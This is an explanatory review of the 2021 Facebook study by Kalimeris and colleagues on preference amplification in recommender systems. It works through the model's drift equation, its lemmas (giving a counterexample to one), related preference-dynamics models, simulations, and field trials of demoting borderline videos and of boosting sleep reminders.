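# Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems: the 2021 Facebook Study by Kalimeris and Colleagues

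## The study and its model of a recommender and a drifting user

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will like and uses those predictions to choose which items (videos, songs, news articles) to show. It learns from the user's reactions, which depend on what it chose to show, so recommendations and reactions form a feedback loop. Preference amplification occurs when a user's interests narrow towards the recommended content as the loop repeats.

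The name "preference amplification" comes from *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a 2021 paper by Dimitris Kalimeris of Harvard University and Smriti Bhagat, Shankar Kalyanaraman and Udi Weinsberg of Facebook. They presented it that August at KDD, an annual data mining conference held online that year.

The paper opens with the example of a user who is curious about objectionable videos. The recommender shows a few, the user responds well, and the recommender learns to show more. Over time, such videos can come to dominate the feed. The user's tastes may also change, so that they seek out videos they were at first only curious about. Including this change is unusual, because much research on recommender systems assumes that tastes are fixed, as Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) observed in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. Under that assumption,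 a feed full of objectionable videos would only reflect what the user already wanted.

In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary for Facebook's research site, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when a system amplifies interactions that do not reflect the user's real preferences, or when those preferences have already drifted towards items that harm the user in the long run. They built a mathematical model of one user and one recommender, and used it to argue that the pair never reaches a stable state. They also tried a remedy on Facebook's video feed.

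The closest earlier model came from Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), they gave the user a separate interest number for each item. In their simulations, this number moves by a small fixed amount, in one direction after a click and in the opposite direction after no click. Kalimeris and colleagues criticized the model for treating items as independent, so that a click on one crime drama gives no information about the user's interest in another. This is the more serious of their two criticisms, because matrix factorization, the method that the 2021 paper builds on, is designed to learn about one item from reactions to others. They also objected that the theory includes no rule for how the recommender picks items, only the assumption that each item is shown infinitely often. That criticism fits the theorems better than the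 simulations, in which Jiang and colleagues ran five different recommenders.

### How the recommender works

Matrix factorization starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty because each user rates only a small share of the films. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the standard account of the method. It assigns each user and each film a short list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts the numbers until the product of a user's vector and a film's vector is close to the known rating. The same product then fills the empty cells. A vector might hold 20 to 100 numbers. Nobody decides beforehand what they stand for, but some can be interpreted. When Koren and colleagues factorized Netflix's ratings, the first number separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from more serious films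 with strong female leads.

Suppose two numbers describe each film. The first runs from −1 for children's films to +1 for adult films, and the second from −1 for arthouse to +1 for blockbusters, as in *Collaborative filtering*, a page from a Google online course. A user with the vector u = (1, −0.5) wants films for adults and leans towards arthouse. A film's score is s = u·x, where x is the film's vector, so it is the product of the two first numbers plus the product of the two second numbers. An adult arthouse film at (0.8, −0.4) scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, an adult blockbuster at (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and a children's blockbuster at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0.

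Kalimeris and colleagues use the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), to convert the score s into a predicted probability of a like, between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives a probability of one half, so the system predicts a like when the score is positive and a dislike when it is negative.

The system does not always show the item with the highest score. In each round it draws one at random, with a probability proportional to exp(β·s). The system sensitivity β is a positive number that sets how strongly the recommender favours the highest-scoring items. For the three films, with nothing changed but β, the chances of selection are these:

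| Film | Score | Predicted chance of a like | Shown at β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult arthouse | 1.0 | 73.1% | 48.2% | 61.3% | 79.1% | 99.9% |
| Adult blockbuster | 0.3 | 57.4% | 34.0% | 30.4% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Children's blockbuster | −1.0 | 26.9% | 17.7% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

At β = 10, the system almost never recommends the adult blockbuster, even though it predicts that the user would probably like it. The formula uses only the product of β and s, so doubling every number in u has the same effect on selection as doubling β. The feed therefore narrows as the user vector grows longer, even if β stays the same.

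After each recommendation the user gives feedback y, which is 1 for a like (or a click, or a view) and 0 otherwise. The system then adjusts u by gradient descent, a step in the direction that makes the prediction less wrong. For a single item the rule comes to

new u = u + η·(y − σ(s))·x

where η is the step size. Suppose the system shows the adult blockbuster and the user likes it. The prediction was 0.574, so the error is 0.426, and with η = 1 the user vector moves from (1, −0.5) to about (1.26, −0.24). The blockbuster's score rises from 0.3 to 0.61. The arthouse film's score rises too, from 1.0 to 1.10, without any reaction to that film, because both are films for adults. The film vectors stay where they are throughout.

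For their proofs, Kalimeris and colleagues replace the single random draw with its average over all items, each weighted by its chance of selection. The average gap between the true and predicted probabilities of a like then determines how u changes. If the predictions were right for every item, u would not change.

The 2021 model omits two parts of the textbook recommender described by Koren and colleagues. One is a penalty on large vectors, which keeps the system from overfitting to a few ratings. The other is a set of separate terms for films that everybody rates highly and for users who rate everything low. The missing penalty will matter once u starts to grow.

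Recommenders still use scoring by a product of two vectors. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, called such models canonical and by some measures still the state of the art. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that the social network X published the code of its feed in January 2026. According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, the feed finds candidate posts by multiplying a user vector by post vectors. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then ranks the candidates by how likely the user is to engage with them. The model in the 2021 paper therefore resembles the stage that finds candidates, which is probably not the stage that decides which posts come first.

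### The user who drifts

In the textbook version u is an estimate of tastes that the user has anyway. Kalimeris and colleagues build their user the other way round, starting from the system's prediction. The true probability that the user likes an item x is

π(x) = σ(s) + γ·α·r(s)

The first term is the prediction. The second is the drift, the gap between how likely the user is to like the item and what the system predicts. Its size depends on the user sensitivity γ, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for people who are easier to influence. The drift function is r(z) = K·z·exp(−z²), where the constant K, about 2.33, keeps r between −1 and 1. The factor α equals 1 − σ(s) when s is zero or more and σ(s) when s is negative, which keeps π between 0 and 1. Since r has the same sign as the score, the user is more likely to like positive-scoring items than the system predicts, and less likely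 to like negative-scoring ones.

For the same adult blockbuster, with s = 0.3, and a user with γ = 0.5, the prediction is 0.574. The drift function gives 2.33 × 0.3 × exp(−0.09), or about 0.639, and α is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. The drift is 0.5 × 0.426 × 0.639, or 0.136, so the true probability is about 0.710. By symmetry, a film with a score of −0.3 has a prediction of 0.426 and a true probability of 0.290.

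The drift fades for strongly liked items. The gap between the same user's true probability and the prediction is widest at a score of about 0.57, where it is roughly 0.17. At a score of 1.0, the true probability is 0.846 and the prediction is 0.731, a gap of 0.115. At 2.0, they are 0.886 and 0.881, a gap of 0.005. Kalimeris and colleagues give the psychological explanation that somebody who already has a firm opinion of an item, and of others like it, is unlikely to change it much. In the formula, most of the fading comes from exp(−z²). Between scores of 1 and 2, r falls to a tenth of its value, while α falls by a little more than half because there is less room left below a probability of 1. The drift is still above zero for strongly liked items, since it is zero only at a score of zero.

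Kalimeris and colleagues did not derive this curve from measurements of real users. They note that similar functions appear in models of political opinion, citing *When Pull Turns to Shove* (Sabin-Miller and Abrams, 2020), but the resemblance is loose. In that model, a person's reaction depends on the distance between a message and the person's own belief. A message close to the belief pulls it nearer, and one beyond a set distance pushes it away. The drift function in the 2021 paper depends only on the system's score and never switches from attraction to repulsion. It more closely resembles another part of Sabin-Miller and Abrams's equation, a factor of 1 − b² that slows all movement as a belief b approaches either extreme, −1 or +1.

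More oddly, the equation gives the user no tastes apart from the score. If Facebook wiped the user's profile and set u to zero, every score and the drift would be zero, and the user would at that moment like every item with probability one half. Seeing an item affects the user's tastes only through feedback, which changes u. The equation applies drift even to items the user has never seen, although the paper motivates drift with a reader who enjoys an article and then wants more of the same. Kalimeris and colleagues describe γ as part of a bound on how far the user can stray from the prediction, but their equation makes the user stray by exactly that amount for every item in every round.

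Curmei and colleagues object that a user model built this way, in which the estimated preferences act directly on the true ones, may have the causal relationship between recommendations and preferences wrong. Dean and Morgenstern avoid this problem by giving the user a preference vector p, separate from the system's estimate. When the system shows an item with vector q, p moves by η·(p·q)·q and is then rescaled to length 1. An item the user likes draws p towards it, an item the user dislikes drives p away, and an item that never appears has no effect. The recommender has to infer p from the user's reactions. This model seems more natural, but it requires following two changing vectors, the user's tastes and the system's estimate of them, while Kalimeris and colleagues need only one.

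### Echo chamber, filter bubble and preference amplification

Outside this literature, an echo chamber usually involves other people. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey 129 studies and commonly define an echo chamber as an environment in which repeated contact with like-minded peers or sources reinforces a person's views. A filter bubble, as the writer Eli Pariser used the term, arises when personalised algorithms show people content close to what they already believe. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

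The 2021 model has one user, one recommender and no peers, and the terms "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" have narrower meanings in it. An echo chamber is the user's likes and dislikes becoming more extreme, and a filter bubble is the system narrowing the range of items it shows. Jiang and colleagues had already made much the same distinction between an effect on the user and an effect on the system.

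Filter bubbles and echo chambers can each occur alone. Suppose a viewer likes crime dramas seven times in ten, and this never changes. A recommender that starts with no data on the viewer will detect the taste and, if β is high, soon show little else. This is a filter bubble without an echo chamber, because the viewer has not changed. (The 2021 model cannot produce this case, because its user has no fixed taste for the system to discover.) Now suppose the recommender draws evenly from the whole catalogue and the viewer's tastes can change. Each crime drama shown makes the viewer like crime dramas slightly more, and each musical makes the viewer dislike musicals slightly more. The tastes grow extreme while the range of recommendations stays as wide as ever. Jiang and colleagues found this in their own model, where interests went to extremes, though slowly, even under uniformly random recommendations.

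Neither viewer is a case of preference amplification as the paper's abstract defines it, because the first viewer's interests do not narrow and the second has no favoured content to narrow towards. An example that fits would be a viewer whose feed fills with crime dramas and who, as a result, comes to like them nine times in ten and loses interest in the rest. Bhagat and colleagues' summary defines the term more loosely, as a slight preference for some category leading to ever higher concentrations of that category among the recommendations. Under that definition the first viewer, whose tastes are fixed, would count too. The difference affects what could serve as evidence, because a platform can count what it shows much more easily than it can observe a change in what somebody wants.

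## Why the model never settles, and which assumptions that needs

A fixed point is a state of user and system that the next round leaves unchanged. In the 2021 model, the user vector u determines the scores, the chances of selection and the user's true probabilities, so a fixed point is a value of u at which the average update is zero. Kalimeris and colleagues call a fixed point stable if a vector that starts close to it stays close, and attracting if a vector that starts close converges to it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl has both properties, while one balanced on top of a ball has neither. They looked for a fixed point with both properties because they could then predict where user and system end up.

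### The only fixed point is total indifference

The average update adds η·v to u, where η is the step size and v is the sum, over all items, of

(chance of selection) × (drift) × x

The drift always has the same sign as the score, so it equals the score s times some positive number c. Multiplying v by u turns each x into a score and gives

u·v = sum over items of (chance of selection) × c × s²

No term in this sum can be negative. At a fixed point v is zero, so the sum is zero and every score must be zero. If the items span all feature dimensions, only u = 0 gives every item a score of zero. This is Lemma 1, which states that the only fixed point is a user who likes each item with probability one half. The spanning condition is mild for a large catalogue. It would fail if every film had a zero in the second position, because u = (0, 1) would then also give every film a score of zero and be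 a fixed point.

Lemma 2 follows in one more line. The squared length of the new vector is

‖u + ηv‖² = ‖u‖² + 2η(u·v) + η²‖v‖²

From any start other than zero, u·v is positive, so the vector gets longer in every round and can never converge to zero. Zero is the only fixed point, and it is not attracting, so a user with even the slightest leaning moves away from it. Kalimeris and colleagues reach the same result through the eigenvalues of a matrix. Bhagat and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their summary that "no such fixed point exists", since zero is one.

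The argument assumes only that every item has some chance of being selected and that the drift has the same sign as the score. The exact drift curve and the value of β don't matter. The vector would also grow longer if the recommender picked items uniformly at random, so the result does not depend on a filter bubble.

Lemma 2 is about the average update, and a single update can still shorten the vector u. For example, with a single item x = 1, u = 0.3 and a step size of 1, one dislike moves u to −0.274.

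### How fast the vector grows

The case of one item with x = 1, γ = 0.5 and a step size of 1 is simple enough to follow by hand. Using average updates from u = 0.3, the formulas give these values:

| Rounds | u | Predicted chance of a like | True chance of a like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.574 | 0.710 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.607 | 0.772 |
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.646 | 0.819 |
| 3 | 0.774 | 0.684 | 0.841 |
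| 10 | 1.42 | 0.806 | 0.848 |
| 200 | 2.32 | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| 2,000 | 2.77 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.69 | 0.976 | 0.976 |

The value of u never stops growing. If it stayed below some limit, each round would still add at least a fixed minimum, so u would eventually exceed it. But growth slows greatly because the drift fades at high scores. Around u = 2.7, each further 0.1 takes about 1.8 times as many rounds as the 0.1 before it. In the long run, u grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kalimeris and colleagues left the rate of growth as an open question, and this result answers it only for the simplest case.

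Preferences change much faster in the early rounds. A user who starts almost perfectly indifferent, at u = 0.001, passes 0.3 in the thirteenth round. So in this model a user develops a strong preference quickly, and it then keeps growing very slowly.

Kalimeris and colleagues state their results for any choice of step sizes. That is correct for the lengthening in Lemma 2, but a length can increase forever and still stay below a limit. The drift is never larger than γ/2, so if the step sizes have a finite sum, the total distance that u can travel is finite as well. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, u in the one-item example levels off near 0.605. The system then predicts a like with probability 0.65, while the true figure is 0.82. Learning has stopped before prediction and user agree. (Slower learning is also one of the remedies that Kalimeris and colleagues simulate.)

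The penalty on large vectors, which the textbook recommender has and the 2021 model lacks, changes the result more. If each update also subtracts a tenth of u, the one-item vector stops at about 1.05, where the drift and the penalty cancel, and it returns there after a small disturbance. With a penalty of a hundredth, it stops at about 1.70. With many items, the penalty still keeps the vector's length bounded, because the penalty grows in proportion to the vector while the drift cannot exceed a fixed limit. The claim that the pair never settles therefore holds only if the learner has no penalty and its steps do not shrink too quickly.

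### The error in Lemma 3

In Lemma 3, titled "Score amplification and Echo Chambers", Kalimeris and colleagues try to prove that every nonzero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero in every round. This is a stronger claim than that the user vector gets longer, since a longer vector does not by itself make every like and dislike more extreme. The lemma assumes XXᵀ = I, where X is the table whose columns are the item vectors. This means that the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale.

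The last step of the proof needs a different condition, XᵀX = I. The entries of XᵀX are the inner products of the item vectors, so the condition requires these vectors to have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. This is impossible when items outnumber features, as they do in any real catalogue. It is also impossible after the preprocessing that the paper recommends, which begins by subtracting the average item, because the item vectors then add up to zero and perpendicular vectors of length 1 cannot. When the condition does hold, a reaction to one item changes no other item's score. Kalimeris and colleagues criticized the model by Jiang and colleagues for this same independence between items.

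The failure is real and not just a gap in the proof. The following counterexample is an independent check, and applies the paper's own equations to three items in two dimensions:

- item 1: √(2/3)·(1, 0)
- item 2: √(2/3)·(−1/2, √3/2)
- item 3: √(2/3)·(−1/2, −√3/2)

These satisfy XXᵀ = I. With u = (0.1, 1), β = 1, γ = 0.5 and a step size of 1, the average updates give:

| Rounds | Score of item 1 | Score of item 2 | Score of item 3 | Length of u |
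|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.666 | −0.748 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.731 | −0.798 | 1.085 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.797 | −0.846 | 1.163 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.861 | −0.890 | 1.239 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.923 | −0.931 | 1.311 |
| 5 | −0.014 | 0.983 | −0.968 | 1.380 |

The system shows item 2 in 56% of cases in the first round. The user's reactions to it pull u towards item 2, which points partly away from item 1. The score of item 1 falls at once and turns negative in the fifth round, so both parts of the lemma fail. No correction seems to have appeared.

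When XXᵀ = I, scores still grow in aggregate, because the sum of their squares equals the squared length of u, which Lemma 2 shows is rising (here from 1.010 to 1.177 in the first round). If the step size stays constant, the length grows without limit, so at least some scores must become extreme. But the mathematics does not support the claim that every taste grows stronger. A mild liking can disappear because the system keeps showing something the user likes more, which is arguably a more realistic picture of how interests narrow.

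### A user who always outruns the prediction

Lemmas 1 and 2 are sound, but they assume a user who is always keener than predicted on whatever the system predicts the user will like. Each time the system corrects its estimate upwards, the equation makes the user keener than the corrected estimate, so the process never ends.

The process would stop if the user's taste were fixed. If the user likes the single item eight times in ten whatever the system predicts, u rises to 1.386, where the prediction is also 0.8, and stays there. Even a small share of fixed taste is enough to stop the process. Suppose nine-tenths of the user's probability of liking the item follows the 2021 equation and one-tenth comes from a fixed probability of 0.7. In the one-item example, u then settles at about 1.71, where the predicted and actual probabilities are both 0.847.

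In that example the user ends up well above the 0.7 of the fixed taste, so preferences can be amplified and then settle. Kalimeris and colleagues regard an asymptotically stable fixed point as ruling out the formation of echo chambers, because reinforcement stops there. But reinforcement may already have amplified the user's preferences by then, so where the pair settles matters more than whether it does.

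The drift could also run the other way. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly get bored with recommendations that are too similar, and they describe boredom as a negative feedback loop. In the 2021 equation, this would reverse the sign of the drift, making the user less keen than predicted on whatever the system favours. In the one-item example, u then goes from 0.300 to 0.164, 0.079 and 0.035, and indifference becomes an attracting fixed point. Real users presumably get drawn into some things and tired of others. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that the first tendency is always stronger.

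### Where preferences end up in other models

The model by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to the 2021 conclusion. They proved two theorems about a user's interest in one item that the system shows repeatedly. The weaker theorem assumes a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Under a further technical condition, interest eventually strays arbitrarily far from its starting value. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an interest that moves up or down by coin toss meets the condition too. The stronger theorem also assumes that the steps are limited in size and that, far from zero, the average push outwards stays above some fixed minimum. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and does not come back.

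Those conditions concern only the user, so interests can run to extremes even under random recommendations. The recommender affects how quickly this happens. Jiang and colleagues propose adding items continually, so that the system need not show any one of them endlessly. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, growing the catalogue with the square root of time stopped interests from running to extremes under random recommendation. Thompson sampling, a common method for balancing exploration against known favourites, needed a catalogue that grew in proportion to time. No growth rate they tried was enough for a recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's interests.

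Jiang and colleagues' appendix also includes users whose interests settle. If interest in an item loses a tenth of its value each round and gains a constant 0.1, it converges to 1 from any start. The extremes therefore come from assumptions about the user, as they do in the 2021 paper, but the pace differs. In their simulated model, the distance of interests from their starting point eventually grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Drift in the 2021 model slows over time, so it would not satisfy Jiang and colleagues' stronger theorem.

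Dean and Morgenstern keep the self-reinforcement but fix the length of the preference vector at 1, so only its direction can change. If the system shows the same item every time and the user likes it even slightly, the preference settles on that item, whichever one the system chose. For example, if the product of preference and item starts at 0.2 and the user's step size is 0.1, their formula gives 0.96 after 30 rounds. A recommender can therefore get high ratings while learning very little about the user, since it only has to find something the user does not dislike and keep showing it.

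Random recommendations can do the opposite in this model and hold preferences nearly still. If a user's preference points due east and the system shows two items, 30 degrees to either side of it, each half the time, the pulls cancel on average and the preference stays close to east. If the items are 60 degrees to either side, any chance deviation to the north or south tends to grow, and the preference turns towards one of those directions. Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee therefore requires a suitably rich set of items and carefully chosen probabilities. The user must become less sensitive over time, because with a constant step size each new item keeps moving the preference noticeably. The system must also know the initial preference. Dean and Morgenstern showed that reactions can in principle reveal it, but left a method for estimating it from noisy reactions to future work.

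Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied a recommender designed as if users' tastes were fixed, although they move towards what it recommends. Under certain conditions, the recommender still learns users' preferences. The more it exploits what it has learnt, the more it can polarize users.

Weinsberg and Kalyanaraman, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later worked on *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), which models users differently. It gives each user an inherent profile, a lasting disposition that keeps pulling the current profile back. In each round, the new profile is a weighted average of the inherent profile, the item the user has just chosen and the current profile. At a stationary point, the pull of the inherent profile balances the pull of the chosen items.

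The profile in this model cannot grow without bound, because each step goes only part of the way towards a fixed target. This would be true even without the pull back, which affects where the profile comes to rest. A stationary point always exists, by Brouwer's theorem on continuous maps. It is harder to prove that there is only one. Chee and colleagues do so under a condition that limits the product of the lengths of the item vectors and the inherent profile. They believe they can always meet this condition by shrinking the item vectors and stretching the inherent profile by the same factor, but that leaves the product unchanged. With the settings of their film experiments, the limit is tiny. They left open when a user's profile is guaranteed to reach the stationary point, but the simulated profiles converged to it in every experiment.

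Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, added users who notice their own opinions changing. These users also have an innate opinion that pulls them back, and they click less often when their current opinion has moved too far from it. If recommendations and friends' opinions stay far enough from the innate opinion, the probability of clicking falls to zero, and the recommender loses its direct influence.

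### Why a penalty on harm can change nothing

Chee and colleagues used their model to study how a recommender should limit harm. Their recommender never shows harmful items, but the user can turn down its suggestions and pick something from the whole internet, including harmful material. The recommender maximizes the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm, where λ sets how much harm counts.

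If tastes are fixed, λ makes no difference. Let p be the probability that the user accepts a recommendation, and h the probability that a user who turns it down picks something harmful. The objective is then

p − λ(1 − p)h = p(1 + λh) − λh

If h is constant, the objective rises with p for every λ, so the best policy is to show the items with the highest scores. A platform could include harm in its objective and still show the same feed as one that ignored harm. Once tastes change, h depends on what the system has shown, and the two objectives are no longer equivalent.

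Chee and colleagues proved that an obvious fix can perform arbitrarily badly. The fix is to find the best policy for the current profile, work out the profile that policy leads to, and repeat. It can fail because each policy step treats the profile as fixed and so again ignores λ. Their own method follows the gradient of the objective, including the policy's effect on the stationary profile.

They compared the methods on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. For each of five genres they took 100 films and 100 users, and set λ to 100. The table gives the average probabilities of a click and of harm for three of the genres.

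| Policy | Action: click | Action: harm | Fantasy: click | Fantasy: harm | Sci-fi: click | Sci-fi: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 81.0% | 5.5% | 64.9% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 3.7% |
| Alternating | 77.4% | 7.0% | 66.2% | 3.4% | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Tastes treated as fixed | 77.8% | 7.1% | 60.3% | 4.0% | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Random | 48.7% | 16.2% | 22.3% | 8.2% | 38.5% | 12.9% |

The gradient method usually does better on both clicks and harm, although for fantasy films the alternating method gets slightly more clicks with the same harm. The headline improvement of up to 77% is in the combined objective for science fiction, measured against random recommendations. It is about 37% when measured against the policy that treats tastes as fixed. The starting profiles come from real ratings, but Chee and colleagues simulated all the later changes in taste, so the experiment cannot show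 whether real viewers have an inherent profile that pulls them back.

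## Simulations, demotion and the trial on Facebook's video feed

The proofs describe the user vector, so Kalimeris and colleagues simulated the model to see what happens to the feed as well. They used four catalogues, with 15 features per item and a step size of 1. Two are synthetic and hold 100,000 items each. In the first, every feature is a random number between −1 and 1. In the second, 1% of the items stand for problematic content and have all 15 features between 0.8 and 1, while the features of the other 99% lie between −1 and 0.8. The 1% figure matches estimates of how common problematic content is on real platforms. Each synthetic run lasted 200 rounds and started from a random user vector with entries between −0.3 and 0.3.

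The other two catalogues come from MovieLens film ratings and Yahoo song ratings. Kalimeris and colleagues picked the 50 users with the most ratings in each dataset, counted a rating of at least 3.5 out of 5 as a like, and factorized the result to get vectors for the users and for 10,208 films and 982 songs. These runs lasted 750 rounds. Only the starting vectors come from real ratings. The drift equation generates every later reaction, so the runs can show how the equation behaves with a realistic catalogue but not whether real users' preferences drift.

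### How the feed narrowed

The user vector grew longer on all four catalogues, as Lemma 2 guarantees. The average predicted chance of a like moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for items with negative scores. Kalimeris and colleagues regrouped the items by sign in every round, so an item whose score fell below zero would have changed groups. The diverging averages are therefore compatible with the sign changes that refute Lemma 3.

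Kalimeris and colleagues tracked the share of recommendations that went to the 5% of items whose vectors were closest in direction to the user's starting vector. These items came to dominate the feed, and did so faster when the system sensitivity β was higher.

Raising β from 0.5 to 2 made the user vector grow more slowly on the synthetic catalogues but faster on the real ones. The slower growth is probably because a higher β makes the recommender show mostly high-scoring items, for which drift has nearly faded. A feed can therefore narrow quickly while the user's preferences change slowly.

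A higher user sensitivity γ strengthened every effect. Kalimeris and colleagues concluded that the extent of the problem is ultimately up to the user, but under their formula it depends just as much on the platform, which sets the step size. In the averaged update, γ appears only multiplied by the step size, so a user with γ = 0.8 and a step size of 0.5 follows exactly the same path as one with γ = 0.4 and a step size of 1.

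All these runs used averages. In an appendix, Kalimeris and colleagues ran simulations in which the system showed 30 randomly drawn items per round and the user liked or disliked each one at random, with the model's probabilities. The user vector still grew on every catalogue, but the feed narrowed less, and the amount of narrowing varied greatly with the starting vector. Randomness may not be the only reason, because they also cut the step size to 0.1 without adding rounds, which made 200 rounds roughly equivalent to 20 rounds of the main simulations.

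### Removing items and slowing the learning

Kalimeris and colleagues then tried two remedies on the catalogue with problematic items. They gave every user a starting vector with only positive entries, to represent people interested in such items.

The first remedy removes problematic items for everyone. Kalimeris and colleagues reduced the problematic share of the catalogue in steps from 1% to 0.1%, but at every level, problematic items still made up a growing share of recommendations over the rounds. The user liked permitted items that suited their initial tastes, which moved the user vector further in the same direction and raised the scores of the problematic items, even if the system had hardly shown any. On a real platform, borderline videos might lead a user to worse ones in this way.

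The set-up makes this result hard to avoid. A problematic item has at least 0.8 in every feature and a permitted item at most 0.8. For a user vector with only positive entries, every problematic item therefore scores at least as high as every permitted one, and removing nine-tenths of them leaves that order unchanged. The selection formula shows what removal does achieve. The table assumes β = 1 and a user vector with 15 equal entries, and gives the problematic items' share of recommendations:

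| Each entry of the user vector | 1% of the catalogue | 0.1% of the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 43% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 92% | 52% |

Removal helps a great deal early on, but it divides the weight of these items by ten only once, while growth in the user vector keeps multiplying it. Removal could work better in real catalogues than it does here, because a problematic video there need not be an extreme version of everything the user likes.

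The second remedy, personalized demotion, keeps the items in the catalogue but shows them less often to particular users. In the simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues did this indirectly by slowing the learning. One schedule lowered the step size every 20 rounds, to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Another lowered it more gradually, using the square root of the number of reductions. A third gave each feature its own step size, 1 divided by the user's current entry for that feature, which was meant to make large entries change more slowly. As written, this rule also speeds up learning for entries between 0 and 1 and reverses its direction for negative ones. Kalimeris and colleagues report that slower updates weakened both the echo chamber and the filter bubble.

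Over 200 rounds, the step sizes add up to about 59 with the first schedule and about 80 with the second, compared with 200 when the step size stays at 1. The slower systems had simply moved less by the end. Both sums would grow without limit if the run continued, so these schedules delay amplification but do not cap it.

The user in this model has no tastes apart from the system's estimate, so slowing the system's learning also slows changes in the user's tastes by definition. A real person could keep developing a taste for whatever the feed contained, however slowly the recommender updated. A slower recommender would also take longer to detect that someone had lost interest.

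### The trial on Facebook

Changing the learning rate of a recommender in production was not feasible, so for the trial Kalimeris and colleagues lowered scores directly. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that a video contained borderline nudity. These videos were mild and broke no Facebook rules, but users might find them a problem after repeated exposure. The trial covered users for whom they made up, on average, more than 25% of the videos seen over a week. In the treatment group, the system multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1. The trial ran for three weeks, with 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups.

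Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at the start. The treatment group then saw progressively less than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. The treatment group's overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. In their summary, Bhagat and colleagues give the increase as 2% rather than up to 2%.

The trial shows that demotion can reduce heavy users' exposure to one kind of video on a large platform, apparently without reducing interactions. This is useful to know because fear of losing engagement is an obvious reason for a platform not to act. The evidence that demotion increased interactions is weaker. Kalimeris and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 2% increase, and they call their evidence on engagement preliminary. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 percentage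 points if the standard deviation of interactions across users equals the average, and about 1.5 points if it is twice the average. A few people usually account for a large part of all likes and comments, so the larger figure seems more realistic, and a true effect of zero would then be quite possible.

Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that echo chambers around particular features can give users a bad experience. The trial doesn't show that these users were in an echo chamber as the paper defines it, because nobody measured their preferences. Their tastes may not have changed, and the recommender may have overestimated their interest in borderline nudity. People may also watch such videos but hesitate to like or comment on them where friends can see, in which case almost any replacement would get more interactions.

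The widening gap in exposure isn't evidence of drift either. Once the system shows fewer of these videos, it receives fewer positive reactions to them and may lower its estimate of the user's interest. That would widen the gap even if the user's tastes were fixed.

The model also doesn't clearly predict whether demotion will raise or lower interactions. Suppose demotion replaces a video that has a score of 2 with one that has a score of 1. For a user with γ = 0.5, the true chance of a like falls from 88.6% to 84.6%. For a more sensitive user with γ = 0.8, it rises from 88.9% to 91.6%, because drift adds so much at middling scores.

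A test of drift would have to end the demotion and then show both groups the same videos. If less exposure had weakened the treatment group's taste for borderline nudity, that group should respond to it less than the control group. Kalimeris and colleagues do not report data from any period after the demotion.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A larger experiment did follow users after the intervention ended. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the scores of these videos for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder appeared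 in their feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. A reminder reached 18.48% of the treatment users and 2.26% of the control users. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but during the campaign week late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher the following week and 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, but this lasting effect is much less certain than the one on late-night use because the weekly estimates are only about twice their standard errors.

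These averages include the many users who never saw a reminder. For users who saw one because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate a 93% increase in late-night use. But they divide the effect by the average for all users. People who are on the app at 3 a.m. already use it more at night than the average user, so their proportional increase must be smaller.

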